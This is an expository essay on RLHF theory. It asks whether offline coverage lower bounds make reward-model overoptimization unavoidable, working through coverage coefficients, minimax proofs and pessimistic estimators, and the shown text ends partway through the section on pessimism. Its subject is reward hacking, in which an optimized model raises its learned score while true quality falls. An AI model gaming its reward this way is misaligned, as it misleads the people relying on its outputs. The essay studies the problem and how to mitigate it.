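# Do offline coverage lower bounds make reward-model overoptimization unavoidable?

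## Reward models, regret and coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgements as a numerical score, and an optimizer adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is an estimate fitted to a finite set of comparisons, and when the language model is optimized against it past some point, the score keeps rising while the quality that people wanted falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking.

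Whether anyone can avoid reward-model overoptimization without collecting new judgements is partly a mathematical question. The theory of offline learning addresses that part by studying what a learner can achieve from a fixed dataset. Its central quantity is coverage, which is roughly how well the dataset represents the responses an optimized model gives.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF, which became widely known through ChatGPT, as now one component of a longer training process. The other components are instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of question and answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used for what no program can check, such as style and the subtler preferences that people find hard to put into words, so the reward model has to stand in for the true objective.

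### From comparisons to a policy

The process starts with a language model that already follows instructions. In the theory, a language model is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. The model before optimization is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

For each prompt in a collection, the reference policy generates two responses and a person picks the better one. Sometimes people rank several responses instead. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how OpenAI used such rankings for InstructGPT and then split them into pairs.

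To turn verdicts into scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward $r^\star(x,y)$, which the learner never sees, and that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^\star(x,a) - r^\star(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

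Two equally good responses each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 in true reward raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%.

The reward model $\hat r$ then comes from maximum likelihood. Among all the scoring functions that a neural network can represent, the fit selects the one that makes the recorded verdicts most probable:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,a_+) - r(x,a_-)\big),$$

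where $a_+$ is the winner and $a_-$ the loser of each comparison.

Only differences between rewards appear in these formulas, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted verdicts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that such a shift also leaves the final optimized policy unchanged. A fair measure of the reward model's error therefore has to ignore the shift, for instance by subtracting each prompt's average score first. The formulas below assume that $\hat r$ and $r^\star$ are already at a common level.

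The last step optimizes a policy against the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

(Here and below, averages also run over prompts.) The KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) take this solution as their target in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, with the true reward in place of the learned one. Even a modest error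 in the scores can move a lot of probability, since with $\beta = 0.1$, scoring half a point above another response multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^5$, about 148.

Best-of-N sampling also optimizes against the reward model, but without any further training. It draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The resulting policy also favors high-scoring responses, and the same theory applies to it.

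### Error, regret and coverage

Three quantities carry the whole argument. The first is the reward-model error, the average squared gap between the learned and the true reward on responses from the reference policy:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^\star(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

The square root of the reward model's mean squared error, $\varepsilon$, is the typical size of its scoring mistakes on the kind of response that people labelled. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, concede that this may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, but it is arguably the most common one in the theory. More data of the same kind reduces this error. Under standard assumptions, the squared error of a maximum-likelihood fit shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons.

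Regret measures the outcome. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy's responses. The regret of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ against a comparator policy $\pi^\star$ is

$$\text{Regret} = J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi),$$

the true quality that the learned policy gives up relative to the comparator. The comparator is a yardstick, and the theorist is free to choose it. Zhu and colleagues choose the best policy there is. Others ask for a guarantee against every comparator at once, and the reference policy is then one of them. Positive regret against the reference policy would mean that the optimization made the model worse.

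Coverage links the two. The density ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the number of times likelier a response is under some policy than under the reference policy. Averaging it over the policy's own responses gives the coverage coefficient:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Large values mean poor coverage, because the policy often gives responses that the reference policy seldom gives and that are therefore rare in the dataset. The smallest possible value is 1, which only the reference policy attains. For a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, the coefficient is one over that response's probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the response once in 25 tries, the coefficient is 25.

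Uniform coverage is a stricter measure, which takes the largest density ratio instead of the average:

$$C_\infty(\pi) = \max_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A single rare response can make the uniform measure, the largest density ratio, very large. Suppose the reference policy gives some response once in a million tries, and an optimized policy gives it once in a thousand but otherwise behaves the same. The largest density ratio is 1,000, but the coverage coefficient is only about 2 because the response is still rare. In the Best-of-N paper, Huang and colleagues expect the uniform measure to be much larger than the coverage coefficient in general, and exponentially larger for some ordinary families of policies.

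The KL divergence in the same example is about 0.006. It averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and the logarithm of 1,000 is only about 7, so the penalty in the standard objective barely registers a change that the coverage coefficient picks up clearly. (The chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure of distance between policies, equals the coverage coefficient up to a shift and a scale.)

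### How error carries over to a new policy

A reward model is trained to be accurate on the reference policy's responses, but the optimizer uses it to score responses from a different policy. Both sides of the dispute rely on the same inequality to bound how much accuracy is lost in this shift.

Let $\Delta(y) = |\hat r(x,y) - r^\star(x,y)|$ be the size of the scoring mistake on a response. Its average under a new policy $\pi$ is a sum over responses, which one can rewrite as an average under the reference policy by multiplying and dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

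$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\Delta(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\Delta(y)\right].$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the product of the root-mean-squares:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\Delta(y)] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]} \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta(y)^2\big]}.$$

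The second factor is $\varepsilon$. In the first, one of the two density ratios turns the average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ back into an average under $\pi$, which leaves the coverage coefficient. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\Delta(y)] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)} \cdot \varepsilon.$$

Take a reward between 0 and 1 and a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05, which sounds respectable.

| Coverage coefficient of the new policy | Bound on its average reward-model error |
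|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 1.00 |

At a coefficient of 400 the bound equals the full range of the reward, so the measured accuracy guarantees nothing. The bound is tight. Suppose the new policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 400 tries, and the reward model is off by a full point on that response and perfect on all others. Its mean squared error under the reference policy is 1/400, or 0.0025, and the square root is 0.05. A reward model that is off by 0.05 on every response has the same mean squared error, so mean squared error alone does not distinguish the two.

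More labels tighten the regret bound. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so a policy with a coverage coefficient of 400 needs 16 times as many comparisons as a policy with a coefficient of 25 for the same bound.

### Covering one policy or covering all of them

To get from error to regret, split the regret into the reward model's mistake about the comparator, its mistake about the learned policy, and the difference between the two policies' scores. If the learned policy simply maximizes the score, the comparator cannot outscore it, and the last part drops out. (A KL penalty adds back a term of at most $\beta$ times the comparator's own KL divergence.) What remains is

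$$\text{Regret} \le \sqrt{C(\pi^\star)} \cdot \varepsilon + \sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} \cdot \varepsilon.$$

The choice of comparator fixes the first term in advance. The second is harder to control because the optimizer selects $\hat\pi$ using $\hat r$ and may well pick a policy that the data hardly cover. In the numbers above, a comparator with coefficient 25 and a learned policy with coefficient 400 give a bound of 1.25 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Ruling this out beforehand would require a bound on the coefficient of every policy the optimizer might choose. This all-policy coverage guarantee is a demanding condition for a dataset to meet.

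A single-policy coverage guarantee requires much less of the data, because the regret depends only on $C(\pi^\star)$, however badly the data cover everything else. The idea owes much to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). Earlier work had mostly assumed either data from an expert, which a learner could imitate, or data that covered every available action, including ones no sensible policy would take. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead measured how far the data departed from one good policy, which put both kinds of data on a single scale.

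Lee and colleagues prove both kinds of guarantee for the same reward model. The bound for the policy that greedily follows the scores depends on the coverage of every response that some candidate reward function would rank first. A pessimistic policy, which judges each option by the lowest value the data leave plausible, has a bound of $2\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)-1}\cdot\varepsilon$, where the $-1$ comes from subtracting each prompt's average. For a comparator with coefficient 25 and an error of 0.05, that is 0.49. This is large on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't depend on how well the data cover other responses the optimizer might choose. Since the reference policy covers itself perfectly, a learner with a single-policy guarantee against every comparator never ends up much worse than the model it started from.

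### What a minimax lower bound means

So far the results are promises that some method does at least so well. A minimax lower bound runs the other way. It has the form

$$\inf_{\text{methods}} \; \sup_{\text{problems}} \; \text{Regret} \ge B,$$

and it means that even the best method has a regret of at least $B$ on the worst problem in a given set. "Method" has a very wide sense here. In the version that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for offline learning, the infimum runs over all policy estimators, that is, over every rule that turns a dataset into a policy. The rule may be one that nobody has invented, or one that no computer could run. A bound of this kind therefore concerns the information in the data, and cleverness or computing power cannot get round it. It also serves as a benchmark: a method whose guarantee matches the lower bound is as good as any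 method can be, by the worst-case standard.

The claim is that for every method there is a problem on which it does badly. For example, a lemma in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) shows that for any offline algorithm there exist a decision problem and a dataset, with poor coverage, on which the algorithm fails. This does not mean there is one problem on which every method does badly. That much stronger claim is false, because for any single problem, a rule that ignores the data and always outputs that problem's best policy has no regret. The rule fails when the problem changes, which is why a lower bound always needs a set of at least two problems that cannot be reliably told apart from the data.

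The person proving the theorem chooses that set. For their lower bound on learning from offline comparisons, Kim and colleagues use target policies that spread probability almost evenly over the responses, and a reference policy picked to cover them badly. This is legitimate because one bad case is enough to refute a general guarantee. But the theorem doesn't show whether the problem a developer actually faces resembles the bad case.

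*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) presents the dispute as a choice between two explanations of overoptimization. It may be an "information-theoretic phenomenon", meaning that the labelled data cover too little for any algorithm to avoid it. Or it may be an "algorithmic phenomenon", meaning that the data contain enough information but existing methods use it poorly, for example by optimizing the wrong objective. The lower bounds are the main evidence for the first explanation, but Huang and colleagues suspect the second.

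## The case that overoptimization is unavoidable

Every proof behind the information-theoretic explanation uses problems that a learner can't reliably tell apart but that require different policies. A method acts much the same way in all of them, so it does badly in at least one. The theorems differ in how much evidence the learner has, and those where it has more make a stronger case for a barrier.

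### Three arms and an uninformative dataset

The lemma in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* concerns a bandit, a decision problem in which a learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives that arm's reward. There are three arms and two possible worlds.

| | Reward of arm 1 | Reward of arm 2 | Reward of arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
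| World 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| World 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every record in the dataset is a pull of arm 1 with a reward of 0. Both worlds would generate exactly this dataset, so more such records would not help tell them apart. A method uses the dataset to set the probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ of choosing each arm, and these are the same in both worlds because the dataset is the same. The regret is $1 - p_3$ in world 1 and $1 - p_2$ in world 2. Since $p_2$ and $p_3$ can't both exceed one half, the regret is at least one half in at least one of the worlds. This result doesn't depend on an unlucky sample, because the rewards have no noise and the dataset never varies.

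This example is a simple version of the barrier if arm 1 stands for the responses that people labelled and arms 2 and 3 stand for responses they never saw. But it is a bit too easy, because the best arm never appears in the data and its coverage coefficient is therefore infinite. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every response some probability, so a large enough dataset would contain even the unusual ones. Supporting the barrier view therefore requires an example in which coverage is poor but not zero.

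### Poor coverage instead of none

Suppose there is one prompt with two separate sets of responses, $A$ and $B$. For example, $A$ could be answers laid out as a table and $B$ answers written as a dialogue. The reference policy gives a response from each set 1% of the time, and the reward model scores every response 0. In one world the true reward is 0.5 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere, and in the other it is 0.5 on $B$ and 0 elsewhere.

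The reward model is wrong by 0.5 on 1% of the reference policy's responses and exactly right on the rest, whichever world is the real one. Its mean squared error is therefore

$$\varepsilon^2 = 0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.05.$$

(Subtracting each prompt's average first, as a fair measure should, changes 0.05 to 0.0497.)

The comparator policy gives only responses from the better set, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. Each of these responses is 100 times as likely under the comparator as under the reference policy, so the comparator's coverage coefficient is 100.

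Now take any method at all. It produces some policy, which answers from $A$ with probability $q_A$ and from $B$ with probability $q_B$. Its regret is $0.5(1 - q_A)$ in the first world and $0.5(1 - q_B)$ in the second, and the two add up to

$$0.5\,(2 - q_A - q_B) \;\ge\; 0.5,$$

because $q_A + q_B$ cannot exceed 1. At least one of the regrets is therefore 0.25 or more.

A method cannot determine which of the two worlds is true, however much computation it does on the reward model. This holds even if it is given the reward model's score and the reference policy's probability for every response, the size of the error, and the fact that one of these two worlds is true. Every method has an average regret of at least 0.25 even if the world is chosen at random, with equal probability, rather than by an adversary.

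The same argument works for sets of any probability $p$ up to one half and any gap $g$ in true reward. The error is then $\varepsilon = g\sqrt{p}$, the coverage coefficient of the comparator is $C = 1/p$, and the regret in one of the worlds is at least

$$\frac{g}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

Keeping the error at 0.05 and making the sets rarer gives this table.

| Probability of each set | Coverage coefficient of the comparator | Gap in true reward | Regret that every method has in some world |
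|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 0.25 | at least 0.125 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.50 | at least 0.25 |
| 0.25% | 400 | 1.00 | at least 0.50 |

The square root arises because the error and the regret weight a mistake differently. A mistake of size $g$ on a set of probability $p$ adds only $g^2 p$ to the mean squared error, so a mistake can be twice as large on a set four times rarer and add the same amount. But the comparator puts all its probability on that set, so the regret includes all of $g$. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the last row is the most extreme case possible for an error of 0.05.

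The construction also allows more than two sets. Suppose we divide all the responses into 100 sets of 1% each and consider 100 worlds, each with a true reward of 0.5 on a different set. Any policy's regrets across the 100 worlds add up to at least $0.5 \times 99 = 49.5$, so its regret is at least 0.495 in one of them. This is within 1% of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound on the reward model's mistake about this comparator. The reference policy has a regret of exactly 0.495 in all 100 worlds, so no method can guarantee an improvement on it, though failing to improve on it is not the same as doing damage.

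### A bound on every algorithm

The two-set example requires the two sets to be equal, but in the Best-of-N paper, Huang and colleagues prove a version for any reference policy. They call the reward model's inaccuracy an "inherent, information-theoretic barrier" and quantify it in Proposition 2.3.

Fix a prompt $x$ and a reference policy. For every alignment algorithm, and for every number $C^\star$ in the range

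$$16 \le C^\star \le \max_\pi C(\pi),$$

one can find a true reward, a reward model whose mean squared error on that prompt is $\varepsilon^2(x)$, and a comparator $\pi^\star$ whose coverage coefficient is at most $C^\star$, such that

$$J(\pi^\star; x) - J(\hat\pi; x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^\star \cdot \varepsilon^2(x)},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the algorithm ends up with. For a coefficient of 100 and an error of 0.05 this is 0.125, half of what the two-set example gives. The upper end of the range hardly matters for language models. It is one over the probability of the rarest response, and a response of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) that each had an even chance already has a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

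The proof starts from the finished policy $\hat\pi$ and builds a true reward that goes against it. For some comparator $\pi^\star$, set

$$r^\star(y) = \hat r(y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{D}\cdot\frac{\pi^\star(y) - \hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{(\pi^\star(y) - \hat\pi(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}.$$

This makes the true reward higher than the reward model's score for responses the comparator is more likely to give than the learned policy, and lower for those it is less likely to give. Dividing by $D$, which measures how far apart the two policies are, makes the mean squared error exactly $\varepsilon^2$. The regret equals the comparator's score under the reward model minus the learned policy's, plus $\varepsilon D$. Huang and colleagues then set every reward-model score to 0, so both policies score the same and the regret is $\varepsilon D$.

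It remains to find a comparator that is far from $\hat\pi$, and there always is one:

- If the learned policy has moved a long way, so that its own coverage coefficient is above $C^\star/8$, the comparator is the reference policy. Then $D^2 = C(\hat\pi) - 1$, which is at least $C^\star/16$ whenever $C^\star$ is 16 or more. The square root of $1/16$ is the constant in the proposition.
- If the learned policy has stayed closer to home, the comparator is a blend of the reference policy and the worst-covered policy there is, mixed so that its coefficient lies between $C^\star/2$ and $C^\star$. Then $D^2$ is at least $C^\star/8$, which is more than the proposition needs.

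Moving far from the reference policy could make the model worse, but an algorithm that stays close could miss a much better policy. If the reward model is uninformative, the algorithm cannot tell which of these risks is real.

The proof also shows why computing power is irrelevant. Huang and colleagues measure an algorithm's computation by the number of responses it samples from the reference policy, each of which comes with its probability and its score. The proposition doesn't depend on that number. Sampling more responses only tells the algorithm more about the reference policy and the reward model, and the argument would hold even if the algorithm knew both perfectly, because it uses only the algorithm's final policy.

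The proof is limited because its constructed reward can take any value, including negative ones, whereas the paper's framework restricts rewards to between zero and a fixed maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula would give a regret of 1.25 for a coefficient of 10,000 and an error of 0.05, which is impossible. The two-set example fixes this because it follows the same square-root law with rewards inside the range, but the bound then cannot exceed the size of the scale.

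The assumption of a blank reward model matters more. If an informative reward model scores the learned policy above the comparator, the bound shrinks by the difference in scores. The proposition therefore describes the case in which the scores don't help in choosing between the candidate policies. Someone who thinks overoptimization is unavoidable can answer that this is the relevant case, because optimization exhausts the useful information in the scores and then continues into the region where they are mostly error. That is plausible, but it is an argument about real reward models that isn't part of the proof.

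### Going back to the labels

A developer also has the labels used to train the reward model, and could perhaps use them to determine which world is the real one.

In the two-set example, enough comparisons would reveal whether the truth favors $A$. If it does, a response from $A$ beats an ordinary one 62% of the time. About 2% of comparisons include exactly one response from $A$, so 1,000 comparisons contain about 20 such pairs. We would expect roughly 12 wins and 8 losses, and a fair coin does at least that well a quarter of the time. With 100,000 comparisons there would be nearly 2,000 such pairs, and the pattern would be clear. But a reward model fitted to that many comparisons would also capture the pattern, and its error would then be smaller than 0.05. The relevant quantity is the regret that remains for a given number of labels when the method can use them in any way.

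Rashidinejad and colleagues answered this for the bandit in 2021. Their dataset has $N$ records, each with an arm and a noisy reward, and the best arm makes up at least a fraction $1/C^\star$ of the records on average. (For a single arm, this is the coverage coefficient again.) When $C^\star$ is 2 or more, every method has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

$$\min\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{N}}\right).$$

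The best arm appears about $N/C^\star$ times in the data, so the average of its noisy rewards is uncertain by about $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$. With $N = 10{,}000$ records and a coefficient of $C^\star = 100$, the best arm appears about 100 times and the uncertainty is about 0.1, so the learner can't distinguish it from an arm that is a few hundredths worse.

Squared reward-model error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ is the same law as $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, and going back to the raw labels doesn't get rid of it. It also persists in richer problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues extend the bound to problems with $S$ different contexts, which for a language model would be prompts. It becomes the order of

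$$\min\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{S(C^\star - 1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}\right).$$

The $S/N$ term remains even when the data come from the best policy, because some prompts will not appear in the data. A similar bound holds for decisions that unfold over many steps, where it also grows with the number of steps that matter. These results are tabular, meaning that nothing learned about one prompt carries over to another. That is a pessimistic assumption for neural networks, which are designed to generalize. But *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives a lower bound with the same square root for problems in which rewards are weighted sums of known features, so generalization alone does not remove the dependence on coverage.

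All these bounds shrink as $N$ grows, so when coverage is finite, enough labels can overcome the barrier. A coefficient of 100 requires only a modest number of labels, so anyone arguing that overoptimization is unavoidable has to show that real coefficients are far larger.

### Why whole responses are expensive to cover

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the main reason for expecting very large coefficients. They study a learner that takes a sequence of $H$ actions, called a trajectory, and a person who compares whole trajectories without rating the individual steps. RLHF fits this description, where each token is a step and each response is a trajectory.

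Coverage can naturally be measured per step or per trajectory. Per-step coverage is computed separately at each step, as the largest ratio of how often the comparator takes an action to how often that action appears in the data. Trajectory coverage is the largest such ratio for a whole sequence. According to Proposition 2 of the paper, the trajectory coefficient can be as large as $C^H$ when the per-step coefficient is only $C$.

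A simple case shows how. Suppose the comparator always takes a certain action, and the policy that generated the data takes it with probability $1/C$ at each step, independently. Every step has a ratio of $C$. The data contain the comparator's full sequence with probability $1/C^H$, so the ratio for the sequence is $C^H$. With $C = 2$ and 20 steps it is already about a million. (The proof that Zhan and colleagues give builds a more extreme case, where the full sequence never occurs in the data and the coefficient is infinite.)

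A language model's probability of producing a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Small changes in token probabilities can therefore greatly change the probability of the whole response, which is what people judge. If optimization makes each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 13,800 times as likely.

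Theorem 2 shows that good coverage of the steps is not enough. For any $C$ above 1 and any trajectory of at least two steps, there are problems with a per-step coefficient of at most $C$ on which every method has a regret of at least the order of $\min(C - 1, 1)$. This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons, so more data of that kind cannot bring the regret below it.

The construction behind it can be illustrated with writing. Suppose a response has two paragraphs, each either formal or casual. Half of the responses in the dataset are formal and then casual, and the other half are casual and then formal. In the first of two possible worlds, a formal paragraph is worth 1 and a casual one 0, and in the second the values are reversed. Each kind of paragraph occurs half of the time in each position, so the per-step coefficient is 2, which suggests good coverage. But every response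 in the dataset is worth exactly 1 in both worlds, so raters choose between them at random, and no number of comparisons can show which world is the real one. The best response is worth 2, and it is formal throughout in the first world and casual throughout in the second. A policy that writes $m$ formal paragraphs on average has a regret of $2 - m$ in the first world and $m$ in the second, so its regret is at least 1 in one of them. If the raters had scored single paragraphs instead, a few labels would have been enough to tell the two worlds apart.

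Theorem 3 gives the price when the data do contain the right trajectories. If the trajectory coefficient is at most $C$, every method has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

$$\min\left(C - 1, \sqrt{\frac{C - 1}{N}}\right).$$

The hard case has two trajectories. One appears in the data with probability $1/C$ and is either slightly better or slightly worse than the other, with a difference just too small to detect with $N$ comparisons. This is the bandit bound with comparisons as the data and whole responses as the arms. At a trajectory coefficient of a million, a learner would need a hundred million comparisons, up to a constant factor, to reduce regret to 0.1.

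This is the strongest argument for the barrier view, because it suggests that very poor coverage is normal when learning from verdicts on whole responses. Its weakness is that Proposition 2 shows only how large the trajectory coefficient can be. An optimized policy might differ from the reference policy at a few important tokens and match it everywhere else. Then most of the ratios are close to 1 and their product stays manageable. The contrast with per-step coverage is also smaller than it looks. In the constructions, the description of a step leaves out the choices that came before it. For a language model, the natural description of a step includes all the text so far, so covering the last step already means covering the whole response. Zhan and colleagues themselves say that further assumptions, for example about the structure of the reward, could relax the requirement.

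### Preferences that no score can represent

The theorems so far assume that a true reward exists. The Bradley-Terry model includes this assumption, so it rules out cyclic preferences. If people prefer $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$, they must prefer $a$ to $b$. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues argue mainly for the algorithmic explanation, but their result without this assumption favors the barrier view.

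With circular preferences there may be no best response, so the goal has to change. The usual replacement is the minimax winner, the policy whose worst result against any rival policy is as good as possible. To measure how far a policy falls short of this, let $\ell(\pi, \pi')$ be twice the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, minus 1. It is 0 for an even match and 1 for a certain win. The shortfall is the duality gap,

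$$\max_\pi \ell(\pi, \hat\pi) - \min_\pi \ell(\hat\pi, \pi),$$

which is simply twice the margin by which the most successful rival beats $\hat\pi$.

Theorem 7.1 of the paper presents two problems that differ only in people's preferences. The true problem is known to be one of the two. In both, the data cover a minimax winner well, with a largest density ratio of at most 2. Yet however many comparisons of this kind a method receives, its expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in at least one of the problems. In that problem, some rival policy beats the learned policy at least about 53% of the time on average.

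Learning can fail even with good coverage, as an example with three responses shows. The reference policy gives $a$ half of the time, $b$ half of the time and $c$ never, and people find $a$ and $b$ equally good. In one world, $a$ beats $c$ in 75% of comparisons and $c$ always beats $b$. In the other, the roles of $a$ and $b$ are reversed. The minimax winner is $a$ in the first world and $b$ in the second, and each has a coverage coefficient of 2. But the data contain only comparisons of $a$ with $b$, which split evenly in both worlds, so the data cannot identify the winner.

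The learner cannot determine whether $a$ or $b$ loses to $c$. It can hedge by sometimes giving $c$, but $c$ loses to the other one. The best compromise gives all three equally often, and some rival still beats it 58% of the time. This could not happen under a Bradley-Terry model, because responses that tie have the same reward and so do equally well against $c$.

Showing that no rival policy is preferred to a given one requires data comparing it with its rivals, which single-policy coverage doesn't provide. Defenders of better algorithms rely on single-policy coverage, so their guarantees no longer apply if human preferences are circular in ways that matter. How far this extends the case for unavoidable overoptimization is less clear. Without a true reward, there is nothing that can fall while the score rises, so the theorem concerns a different failure, and its gap of 1/8 is small. The theorem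 is better understood as showing that a single-policy guarantee doesn't cover every kind of human judgement.

### From the theorems to "unavoidable"

Leaving circular preferences aside, the barrier view's argument has six premises. Two are mathematical theorems, and the other four are assumptions about the systems people build.

1. Proved: for every method that works from a reward model, there is a true reward, consistent with the measured error, that gives the method a regret of at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ against a comparator with a coverage coefficient of at most $C$, provided this fits within the range of the reward.
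2. Proved: a method that works from the $N$ original labels still has a worst-case regret of the order of $\sqrt{C/N}$, and when people compare whole responses, $C$ has to measure the coverage of whole responses.
3. Assumed: the policies that developers hope to reach by optimization are so poorly covered that this regret is large for the number of labels they can afford.
4. Assumed: nothing the developer knows about human judgement rules out the true rewards that make the problem hard, or makes them improbable.
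5. Assumed: nobody collects new labels on the responses that the optimized policy starts to give.
6. Assumed: the regret shows up as a fall in true reward while the score rises, and not just as an improvement that never came.

The conclusion is that no method can avoid overoptimization.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Without it, the first two establish only that a guarantee is impossible. The fourth lets us apply the averaging argument from the two-set example, so a developer who considers the hard worlds equally likely should expect the regret whatever method they use. Getting from "no guarantee" to "unavoidable" therefore depends on what a developer can reasonably believe about human judgement, which no theorem about coverage addresses.

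The third premise has some support because density ratios multiply over a response, but it is a claim about magnitudes and needs measurements. The fifth premise is true by definition in the offline setting, but is a choice in practice. For the sixth premise, the proof of Proposition 2.3 shows an actual decline only for algorithms that move far from the reference policy.

Even if all six premises hold, the theorems establish only the minimum loss of true reward that the data force, and the methods in use may lose far more. For the one-step problems that Rashidinejad and colleagues study, with a coefficient of 2 or more, a pessimistic method has a guarantee that matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms, so a much larger loss there is due to the optimizer. For their many-step problems, a gap remains between the guarantee and the lower bound.

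## The case that the optimizer is at fault

An optimizer that simply maximizes the reward model's score gives a score based on a single comparison as much weight as one based on thousands. According to the algorithmic explanation, this causes much overoptimization, which a better optimizer could avoid with the same labels by being pessimistic wherever labels are scarce.

### One verdict among thousands

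Zhu and colleagues give a small example in which the labels contain enough information and the standard method still fails. A prompt has four possible responses, and two features determine their true reward. Feature 1 lowers it by 1, and feature 2 raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | yes | no | −1 |
| $a_3$ | no | no | 0 |
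| $a_4$ | no | yes | 0.1 |

The learner knows each response's features but has to estimate the two weights from $n$ comparisons. Of these, $n-1$ are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which differ only in feature 2, and one is between $a_2$ and $a_3$, which differ only in feature 1.

Although $a_2$ is one point worse than $a_3$, it wins their single comparison 27% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. No other comparison provides information about feature 1, so if $a_2$ wins, the maximum-likelihood fit gives feature 1 a positive weight. The policy that picks the highest-scoring response then chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$, and its regret is at least 1. More comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ don't correct this, so the expected regret levels off at about 0.27. Theorem 3.9 of the paper gives a weaker lower bound of 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

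Pessimistic maximum likelihood starts from the same estimated weights $\hat\theta$ and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\text{value}(y) = \phi(y)^\top \hat\theta - f \cdot \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi(y)\big\|, \qquad f \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\phi(y)$ lists the features of a response, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared responses differed in each feature, averaged over the dataset. The norm is about 1 for $a_4$, because nearly every comparison tested feature 2. It is about $\sqrt{n}$ for $a_1$ and $a_2$, because only one comparison tested feature 1. Multiplying the norm by $f$ gives the penalty, which shrinks towards zero for $a_4$ as labels accumulate but not for $a_1$ and $a_2$. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

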